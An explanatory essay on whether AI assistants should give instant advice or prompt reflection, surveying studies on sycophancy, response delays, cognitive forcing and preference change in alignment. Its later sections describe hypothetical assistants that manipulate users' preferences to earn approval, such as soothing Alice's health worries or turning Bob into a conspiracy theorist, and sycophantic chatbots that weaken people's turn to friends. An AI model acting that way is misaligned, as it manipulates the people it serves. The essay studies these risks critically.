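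People sometimes prefer an adviser who disagrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked 121 people about their values and then showed them eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who puts family first and has been offered a promotion, one adviser might recommend turning it down to be with the children, and another might recommend turning it down to stay free for a bigger offer. A third might recommend taking it because the money would help the family. People most often preferred to consult the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40 per cent of choices).

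The researchers inferred which decision each person would favour from a questionnaire, so some people may already have agreed with the "opposite" decision. Even so, the result seems to conflict with another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, in which 500 people tried three chatbots and 54.6 per cent wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They said this was mainly because it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. An adviser that argues from a person's own values may also make her feel understood, even if it disagrees with her conclusion.

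### Information, persuasion and early closure

A reply could affect what Ruth wants on Friday by telling her something new, such as that rents in the new city would use up the extra pay. It could also persuade her to give more weight to something she already knew, such as her prospects. Or it could make her stop thinking, which psychologists sometimes call early closure, so that she keeps a preference she would otherwise have dropped.

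These effects would show up at different times. Suppose that 100 people face Ruth's choice. Without an assistant, 60 of them want the new job on Tuesday, but only 45 still want it on Friday, because 15 have looked up the rents. The table uses these invented numbers to show how many would want the job at each point:

| What happens on Tuesday night | Before the reply | Just after | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
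| No assistant | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| The reply gives the rents | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| The reply argues for the new job | 60 | 75 | 45 to 75 |
| The reply ends their thinking | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The reply that gives the rents only makes people change their minds sooner than they would have anyway. The reply that argues for the job persuades 15 people, and that effect may or may not last until Friday. The reply that ends people's thinking changes nobody's mind on Tuesday, so a researcher who asked them just before and just after it would find no effect. Its effect appears only on Friday, and only when they are compared with people who had no assistant. A comparison group matters in any case, because people often change their answers without any advice.

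Some evidence supports each of these effects. In the British trial, people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This fits the idea that they had learned something, although an unfamiliar argument can be as surprising as an unfamiliar fact.

The evidence for persuasion is more direct. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad, so in that experiment, at least, they were not simply deferring to the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views, though this does not show that it changed how they vote.

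The best evidence for early closure comes from another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. They asked 592 people to describe a personal situation, discuss it with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, and then imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. People who used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly than those who used the neutral one that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who used the sycophantic AI would feel this more strongly about 57 per cent of the time. The sycophantic AI group also expected to need slightly more effort to make the friend, partner or relative understand.

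The effect is modest, and the researchers did not check whether people later had the conversation. But if Ruth feels on Tuesday night that she has talked about the job enough, she may not ring her father. He could tell her how much her visits matter to him, which the assistant cannot know.

### Does the effect last?

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day, and the rest had no AI conversations. People generally preferred to take personal questions to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted into the third week. The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70),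 although they spent as much time with others.

This change in preference lasted for weeks, but it concerned whom people wanted to ask for advice, not what they decided. They kept talking to the AI throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the change would last after the conversations stopped.

Akbulut and colleagues surveyed 992 people before and after five daily conversations about relationships. They compared chatbots that knew something about the user with one that didn't, and found that how people saw the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But every group talked to a chatbot, and the last survey came straight after the fifth conversation, so the study can't establish whether talking to a chatbot caused any change or whether the change lasted.

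*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers paid people to give up AI assistants and used a browser extension to block the assistants. The researchers surveyed participants before the break, at the end of it and two weeks later. A study of lasting preferences needs surveys timed like this, but these covered loneliness, mood and well-being, not choices people were facing.

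None of these studies measured people's preferences before the advice, right after it and again weeks later, and none compared instant advice with delayed advice. To test the worry about Ruth directly, researchers would have to give some people the assistant's reply on Tuesday night and others the same reply on Thursday, then ask them all on Friday, and again a month later, which job they wanted.

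## Would slower assistants, or assistants that ask first, help?

Researchers have so far tested delays of seconds or minutes, much shorter than the two days between Ruth's Tuesday night and her Thursday. Some designers hope that even a short wait will act as "positive friction", a deliberate obstacle that gives people a reason to think before they carry on. Others make people do something before they get advice, such as write down their own answer, or have the assistant ask questions before it advises.

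### A longer wait for the same answer

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a GPT-4o chatbot that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Once a reply began, the words appeared at the same speed for everyone. Each person did three tasks, either creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, or advice tasks. One advice task, similar to Ruth's problem, was to say what was missing from a memo that compared a promotion with a new job offer.

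The length of the wait had no clear effect on how many messages people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text, but it did affect how they rated the replies. On a seven-point scale, they rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19).

The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. Of these, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they had used the time themselves, for example to plan their next question.

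Tan and colleagues report no scores for the answers people wrote for each task, so the experiment can't show whether waiting improved anyone's work. Trust ratings didn't clearly change with the wait. Still, NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* warns that people who take slowness as a sign of quality may trust slow systems too much. If Ruth's assistant had paused for 20 seconds before telling her to accept, she might have thought the same recommendation was more carefully considered. Tan and colleagues suggest that designers who add such pauses should tell users about them or let users control them.

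### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing features make a person think before she sees or accepts advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing versions made people either decide first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

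When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time and picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. People in the forcing versions followed it 48 per cent of the time and picked the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, people followed wrong advice 30 per cent of the time without forcing and 26 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, forcing made no clear difference to performance.

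The three forcing versions did not clearly differ, so the experiment gives some support to simply making people wait. But while 30 seconds is enough to form a guess about a plate of food, Ruth needs longer to weigh a career against her father.

The evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing is fairly weak, although other researchers often describe it as effective but unpopular. People found the forcing versions more complex, but their wish to use them often was only slightly lower (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), and that difference could be due to chance. More worryingly, the more someone liked the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its designs by user ratings might choose badly.

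Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can even make people defer more to automated advice.

The benefit of thinking first may depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were city councillors. A company had polluted the water and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. People read seven documents, some irrelevant or unreliable, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, the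 last third, throughout or not at all. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition.

With only 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start. Those who had it for the first third scored an average of 3.80, against 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to score higher. People who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Those who worked alone for 20 minutes and then got the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who never got it, but their essays were less one-sided.

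This is good evidence for thinking before consulting an AI, at least when there is time. But the scores measured how well people argued, not whether they made a good decision or would have made the same one a week later.

### Waiting without thinking

A wait gives people time to think, but they may not use it. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 398 people who wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Some had no AI. The others had an assistant with a coaching mode based on a prompt for guided learning, a directive mode that would write text for them, or both.

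One group had the directive mode from the start. A second group began with the coach and unlocked the directive mode by writing a position and at least one supporting reason. A third group also began with the coach, but a timer unlocked the directive mode once they had waited as long as someone in the second group had taken to unlock it.

The timer unlocked the directive mode for 60 people before they finished. By then, 38 of them had not yet written a position and a reason, and 16 had written nothing at all. The table compares the three groups with AI:

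| How people got the directive mode | People | Messages sent to the assistant | Share of essay copied from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 98 | 3.4 | 47% |
| Unlocked by a timer | 94 | 5.4 | 25% |
| Unlocked by writing | 107 | 7.7 | 27% |

The timer group copied about as little as the group that had to write first, so the writing requirement can't explain why both copied less than the first group. Starting with a coach may have been enough to reduce copying. The writing requirement seems to have made people use the assistant more actively. People who had to write first were also quicker afterwards at checking AI-written passages for mistakes, and about as good at spotting which passages had them.

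The comparison between these two groups is less reliable than a randomized one because Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later. Of the 94 people in the timer group, 34 never got the directive mode, 14 of them because of a software fault.

### How a first answer can harden

People who form their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, but they may also hold on to their answer when they should give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, involving 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People who were least sure of their answer switched to the AI's 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who were most sure. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence seems to have made people more likely to keep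 wrong answers as well as right ones.

Experts can hold on to a first judgement too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made one estimate alone and a second with an AI's help. They gave their own first estimate slightly more weight than the AI's, though the AI's influence grew when they were short of time.

When a question has a right answer, sticking to a first answer does harm only if that answer is wrong. Ruth faces a different risk, that her first answer may become her preference. In the garage-sale game, people who judged the boxes immediately kept their early bias, and people can come to prefer a face because they believe they chose it. If an assistant refused to help Ruth until she said which job she wanted, she might spend the rest of the week defending the answer she typed at eleven on Tuesday night.

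The assistant could instead ask her to write down what she would gain and lose with each job, and what she still needs to find out. She would then have her own reasons to compare with the assistant's, without having already picked a job. None of these experiments tested this approach.

### A dialogue about values

Some assistants ask questions to help people work out what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, describe one that learns what a particular person means by a value such as respect. Their main example is a simple farming game. Four characters each own an orchard, and the user judges whether one of them behaves respectfully while it picks apples. The dialogue goes like this:

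1. The user names the value she wants the character to follow.
2. The system shows her a few scenes, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. For each one, she says in one to three sentences whether the character was respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses the rule behind her answers, for example that the character should stay in its own orchard. It also suggests other things she could consider, such as whether the character picks up garbage or steals apples.
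4. She says whether the guess is right and whether the suggestions matter to her. If her view has changed, she can judge the first scenes again.
5. The system looks for the scene it is least sure how she would judge, and asks her about it.

To find that scene, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |*p*(respectful) − *p*(disrespectful)|

where each *p* is the probability that the language model gives to that judgement. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, it is only 0.1, and there is little point in asking.

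In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether a system could better predict people's judgements of new scenes after a reflective dialogue with them. They compared it with a version that saw people's explanations but held no such dialogue. For 21 people who judged a farming game, the dialogue raised accuracy from 59 to 68 per cent, where guessing would score 50. For nine people who judged whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, it raised accuracy from 53 to 65 per cent. With only nine people, the second gain is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

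The dialogue system's main advantage was needing few examples. In the driving study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements did better, at 79 per cent, but the dialogue system used only six.

More accurate predictions don't show that people's preferences became steadier or better. People judged the test scenes after the dialogue, and several had changed their idea of respect because of the system's suggestions. If the system suggests that picking up garbage is respectful and someone agrees, she will probably judge the later scenes by that rule, and the system will predict her judgements well because it has a record of the conversation. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from values the dialogue supplied rather than uncovered. The researchers also didn't check whether the new definitions lasted.

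### Coaching and telling

A person may also get better at deciding alone if an assistant coaches her instead of telling her the answer. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for evidence of this in a four-week MIT Media Lab study of 67 people. In each of three sessions, people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

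The chatbot improved people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. But on the new items, their accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, mostly because they missed more fakes. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, didn't clearly fall.

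The researchers then used a language model to classify what the chatbot did in each conversation. Guiding questions correlated with slightly worse detection of fake news during the conversation (−0.18) but better detection when people worked alone afterwards (0.29). Giving away the answer at the start correlated with worse detection in the judgements people made before talking to the chatbot (−0.31). In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, said that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn.

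The data don't support such a firm conclusion. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy. This one only just passed the usual test for ruling out chance, and the researchers tested many strategies, which makes a chance result more likely. Cause and effect could also run the other way. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people who were wrong and support people who were right, so poor judges of news may have had more directive conversations because they made more mistakes.

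Not all questions were linked to better judgement. People did worse alone afterwards if the chatbot had asked how confident they were (−0.42). A test of coaching would need to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers, but Rani and colleagues gave everyone the same chatbot.

### Three replies to Ruth

An assistant could have answered Ruth's message on Tuesday night in at least three ways. The first is what she got, an instant recommendation to accept.

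The second is a delayed verdict. The assistant shows a message about considering Ruth's situation, waits 20 seconds and makes the same recommendation in the same words. Ruth might use the time to think about her father, but going by Tan's experiment, she is more likely to conclude that the assistant has thought hard. A longer delay, until eight the next morning, would at least let her sleep first, though she could still ask a different assistant in the meantime.

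In the third version, the assistant asks first. It answers factual questions immediately, such as how Ruth can find out her notice period. Then it asks what an ordinary Wednesday would be like in each job. Ruth writes that on Wednesdays she cooks for her father, and that in the new job she would finally be running a team instead of checking other people's figures. The assistant says that both seem to matter more to her than the pay, and asks whether that is right. It mentions that she could ask the firm for two days a week at home. It then suggests what she could find out before Friday, and offers its own view if she still wants one.

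Even these questions could lead her. If query theory is right, the first one matters most, because it will bring the most reasons to mind. Ruth might lean towards staying if the assistant first asked who would look after her father, or towards going if it first asked where she wanted to be in ten years. Asking the same questions about both jobs would help. A leading question may also be harder to resist than a recommendation, since she can disagree with advice but may not notice that a question has influenced what she thinks about.

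### What asking first costs

The reflective dialogues took people about 16 minutes on average in the farming study and 18 in the driving study. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a decision like Ruth's, but far too long for choosing a film.

Friction also takes effort, and that effort isn't always useful. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people try six kinds of friction in short writing tasks. One made them draft their own answer before the chatbot replied, another limited the chatbot to asking questions, and a third hid its reply unless they held down four keys at once. All six took more time and work than an ordinary chatbot and made people feel more strongly that the writing was theirs. Holding down keys makes copying impractical but doesn't help anyone think, so people may have felt more ownership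 simply because they had typed more of the words themselves. While designing the study, the researchers rejected long waits because they might feel like a punishment in a conversation of short exchanges.

The people who would benefit most from friction may be the least willing to put up with it. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers, describes one who copied the AI's output word for word when nothing prevented it and rejected the friction outright. Forcing may also help some people more than others. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing clearly improved complete answers only among people who enjoyed effortful thinking, though it helped everyone find the right ingredient to remove.

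People who dislike the extra work can switch to a faster product. Tan and colleagues cite research on web search in which people noticed delays of more than about a second and preferred the faster page even when the content was identical. Participants in their own experiment tolerated a 20-second wait well, but they were paid to take part and had no faster chatbot available. If an assistant questions Ruth for 15 minutes, she may switch to a competitor's that answers in four seconds.

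Sometimes delay is dangerous. If Ruth's father has chest pains, she needs an assistant that immediately tells her to call an ambulance, without asking what matters to her. Even in the exercise about polluted water, people with only ten minutes did better when they had help from the start. An assistant therefore has to judge how urgent a request is before deciding whether to ask questions. Ruth had told her assistant about her deadline, so it could easily have judged how urgent her request was.

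## Should an assistant serve immediate or considered preferences?

No matter how an assistant questions Ruth, it has to act on one of her answers. If on Tuesday she wants to send an acceptance letter, but by Friday she would want to send a polite refusal, the assistant can't serve both preferences. Developers face a similar problem when they train an assistant, because they have to decide whose judgements to use and when to ask for them.

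### How a quick rating gets into a model

Developers usually ask people to rate an answer right after they read it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these people have not yet acted on the answer, checked its claims or lived with the results.

Suppose that 100 people with job offers like Ruth's each read two replies. One recommends accepting the job. The other gives some facts, asks questions and leaves the decision open. Straight afterwards, 70 of the 100 prefer the recommendation, but a week later only 40 do. A common training method turns such comparisons into a difference in reward:

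reward for recommendation − reward for questions = ln(share preferring recommendation / share preferring questions)

The immediate ratings give ln(70/30) = 0.85, so training makes recommendations more common. The ratings from a week later give ln(40/60) = −0.41, so training on those instead would make recommendations less common.

The trained model may then affect the next round of ratings. If people get used to quick recommendations, perhaps 75 of the next 100 will prefer them, and the difference in reward will grow to ln(75/25) = 1.10 even though the recommendations are no better. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that regular use of a sycophantic AI can change whom people want to ask for advice. But the researchers didn't train a new model on the participants' ratings, so they tested only part of this feedback loop.

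The raters are also often not the people who need the advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for themselves. Developers therefore learn little from the ratings about what Ruth wants from her life. Raters can still judge hastily, because a confident recommendation may seem more helpful to someone who will never have to follow it.

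### Asking again two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer twice. It prompts them first after a conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping, and again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 such conversations and rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

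People changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32. They lowered their relevance ratings twice as often as they raised them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

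These results are very uncertain because the study had only eight participants. The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the other four measures showed no significant change. All 29 changes to clarity ratings were downward, but this result was not significant either, presumably because the changes came from only a few people. The study also had no comparison group to show how much ratings change when people learn nothing new.

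More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, and the follow-up mostly shows people finding out how good an answer was. Ruth might lower her rating on Friday because the assistant got the rents wrong, or because she realised she wanted to stay near her father. Only the second reason would involve a change in what she wants from the choice.

### Models of people who change their answers

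Unstable answers also make people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained models on participants' choices between kidney patients and tested them on choices left out of the training. When each person had a separate model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and priorities both shifted than for people who were steady on both. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but the model made more errors for every group.

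Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone picks patient A 80 per cent of the time and B the rest, even a model with the correct probabilities can do no better than predict A every time, and it will be wrong in one case in five. A high error rate therefore doesn't prove that the model misrepresents the person's preferences.

For the least steady group, errors became more common as people made more choices after the session used for training. This trend was clear in three of the four sessions tested. Random slips should be equally common soon after training and long after it, so something about these people's choices had probably shifted, perhaps their values or only how much attention they were paying.

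Developers can give recent answers more weight if people are working out what they think, or use training methods that tolerate noise if people are making slips. As Keswani and colleagues point out, choosing the right method requires knowing why the answers changed. It also requires a view about which changes an assistant ought to follow.

### Serving what people choose now

The simplest view is that an assistant should help people with what they want today. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) defends a related theory, that a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires. He rejects the common amendment that counts only the desires she would have with full information.

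The case for serving present choices can rest on autonomy instead of that theory. On this view, Ruth has a right to make her own mistakes. If she asks for an acceptance letter and the assistant withholds it because she may change her mind, it is being paternalistic by overriding her choice for her own good. It may also be wrong about what is good for her, since its only information is what she typed at eleven at night.

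The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, gives a standard example of the difficulty with actual desires. Someone wants to drink from a glass that she thinks contains water, but it contains bleach. A defender of present choices can reply that her present desire is for water, so warning her serves that desire. This reply works because she has a clear aim and a false belief about how to achieve it. Ruth may have no settled aim behind her request for a letter, especially if she formed her preference while reading the assistant's reply.

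Present choices can also conflict with earlier ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both choices are hers, so telling the assistant to respect her choices doesn't settle which one it should follow.

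### Asking a better-informed self

Many philosophers have held that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. Crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to John Rawls and John Harsanyi a century later.

A simple version of this idea wrongly implies that someone who wants to see a film has no reason to look up when it starts, because a fully informed version of her would already know and so wouldn't want to. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton then asks A+ "what he would want his non-idealized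 self A to want" if he were in A's position.

Ruth's ideal adviser would know the rents, the course of her father's illness and what it is like to run the new team. The adviser wouldn't need to ring a letting agent, but might well want Ruth to ring one. The adviser might also know that Ruth would be miserable in a job that suited a more confident person.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach "unworkable". Crazy88 and the co-author set out four of his objections:

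- **Too many advisers.** Ruth's outlook will change, so her fully informed self at 35 may give different advice from her fully informed self at 60. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one against another.
- **Memories of other lives.** Perhaps Ruth can judge some lives only by living them, and living one would bias her view of the next. Her adviser would then have to live each life, forget it before starting another, and recall them all at the end. But remembering life as a manager may be so unlike living it that she still couldn't judge it fairly.
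- **Madness.** Going through so many lives and bouts of amnesia might drive the adviser insane.
- **Contempt for ordinary life.** An adviser used to perfect knowledge might think that someone as limited as Ruth would be better off dead, much as people may undervalue the life they would have after a severe brain injury.

Connie Rosati raised two more objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose someone has little empathy and bluntly tells her friends their faults. Her adviser would need more empathy than she has to understand how this hurts them, but then she may not care what the adviser wants. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist, because anyone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference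 from the inside might have no character of her own that would lead her to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only how hard such an adviser is to imagine. He also notes that Rosati's objections apply to a person who knows everything about her options, not to one who knows as much as she can. This more modest standard is closer to what Ruth needs. She can look up the rents and talk to her father by Friday without living through a dozen other lives.

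Another reply is that an assistant needs only a reasonable estimate of what is good for Ruth, whereas Sobel and Rosati were attacking definitions of it. Crazy88 and their co-author are discussing coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They suggest that the AI could simulate several possible versions of a person and let those versions vote and bargain. This avoids the problems with amnesia because no single version has to live every life.

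Someone still has to decide which versions of a person get a vote. One commenter on the post points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but that this is no reason to give him heroin. Another asks why voting should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as a full answer to conflicts between people.

In practice, nobody can consult Ruth's ideal adviser, so an assistant would have to guess the advice and might fill the gaps with its own leanings. If it tends to favour growth over connection, as the models tested by Chen and colleagues did, it could recommend the new job and sincerely say a wiser Ruth would want it.

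### Approval on looking back

We can ask Ruth a year later whether she is glad she took the job. This requires no imaginary adviser, and by then she will know far more about her new life and herself. It seems reasonable to train assistants to give advice that people later endorse.

However, an assistant could earn this approval by changing the person who gives it. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of Alice's assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and sincerely approving of the assistant, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

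To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues use a model in which the AI's actions can change how a person evaluates them. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and it scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further dose scores 100. If the AI keeps going for *n* steps, the total is

−100 + 100(*n* − 1)

Converting Bob gives a running total of −100 after one step, zero after two and 100 after three. Leaving him alone scores zero, so an AI that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. An AI that counts only Bob's final view has a reason to convert him even in a single step, because it ignores his first reaction.

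Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find a weakness in each:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections don't matter |
| Those she has at the start | She may be held to views she would have outgrown |
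| Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them |
| Those she has at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Those she has now, ignoring the future | The AI may still tempt her with clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must decide which set that is |
| All those she might come to have, none of which may rate the AI worse than doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

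Acting on a person's first preferences can even make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves only his original ambition will keep encouraging him to write, however unhappy he becomes.

The numbers in these examples can't show whether an influence is good. If the same scores described a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, most people would think the teacher was right to continue. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's case can make the influence seem desirable.

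They also suggest that ordinary training from ratings already resembles judgement by a person's final preferences. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so even a rating given after four seconds is a kind of hindsight, and flattery, an air of authority or omissions in the answer could already have swayed her. Waiting a week gives Ruth more time to discover mistakes, but if she keeps using the assistant, it also gives the assistant more time to influence her.

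### Putting a limit on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will change people's preferences and propose limits on how it does so. They argue that an assistant should try to improve a person's well-being without creating too much conflict among her wants, goals and values, or leaving her too dissatisfied when she looks back. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

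Because people look back with the preferences they have by then, Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₜ* ≤ *B*

Each Δ is the distance, at one point in time, between a person's expected preferences with the assistant and those she would have under some baseline, such as having no assistant. The sum of these distances must not exceed a budget, *B*. Each Δ also has a maximum, so that the assistant can't use up the whole budget in one evening.

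The earlier example of 100 people with Ruth's choice shows how this would work. Without an assistant, 60 of them want the new job on Tuesday night and 45 want it on Friday. The table measures influence by how far each reply moves the number who want the job at those two times:

| Reply | Difference on Tuesday night | Difference on Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the rents | 15 | 0 | 15 |
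| Ends people's thinking | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Argues for the job, with a lasting effect | 15 | 30 | 45 |

A budget of 20 would rule out the persuasive reply. But the reply that gives the rents and the reply that stops people from thinking use the same amount of the budget, even though the first only gives people information they would have found later anyway.

A measure of how much people care about money and family, rather than which job they want, could separate these two replies, because learning the rents might then not count as influence. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of measure, the size of the budget and the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational assistant. They also concede that a baseline without any AI doesn't work well if addiction or discrimination has already distorted what people want.

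Researchers also cannot observe one person's baseline, such as what Ruth would have wanted on Friday if she had never asked the assistant. They could estimate the assistant's average influence on a group by giving it to only some people, but an average can hide large effects in opposite directions.

### Giving up preference as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with a standard of good assistance instead of with anyone's preferences. They compare this with other roles, which have their own standards. A good assistant would still learn what Ruth prefers, but it would treat her preferences as evidence about how to help her and give weight to the values behind them.

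They accept that informed preferences are a useful guide when someone changes her mind because she has learned a fact. But preferences can also change through drift, deliberate effort or a major experience, and the new ones need not be better informed than the old. In their view, a good assistant admits that it doesn't know exactly what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed one without pretending to know which option is best. It also lets her values grow without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests.

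Developers could train for this by asking people to judge how well an assistant meets such standards, though those judgements can also be hasty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should agree on the standards collectively.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For Ruth, this might mean that she would approve if she had better information, or that she does approve when she looks back a year later. The two could differ if Claude's advice had changed what she cared about.

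### Who decides what counts as reflection?

People who hold these positions would often want an assistant to do the same thing. Hardly anyone would object to it telling Ruth that the rent would use up her extra pay, whether they care most about her present choice, her informed preferences or her later approval. They start to disagree when she knows the facts but the weight she gives them changes.

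Suppose that by Friday Ruth cares less about living near her father. He may have told her he would hate to hold her back, she may be worn out from thinking about it, or she may have spent three evenings with an assistant that kept bringing the conversation back to her career. She could say "I've thought about it, and I want to go" in all three cases.

Someone who favors serving present choices would accept what Ruth says she wants now. Someone who favors the ideal-adviser view would ask whether she would keep her new view if she had fuller information, but the assistant's developer would have to decide what counts as "fuller." Judging by hindsight depends on Ruth's later views, which the assistant may have helped to shape. Under the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the public would have to agree on which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable.

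Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle this, but they are cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A good friend would probably trust Ruth's change of heart more if it followed a talk with her father than if it followed three evenings of leading questions.

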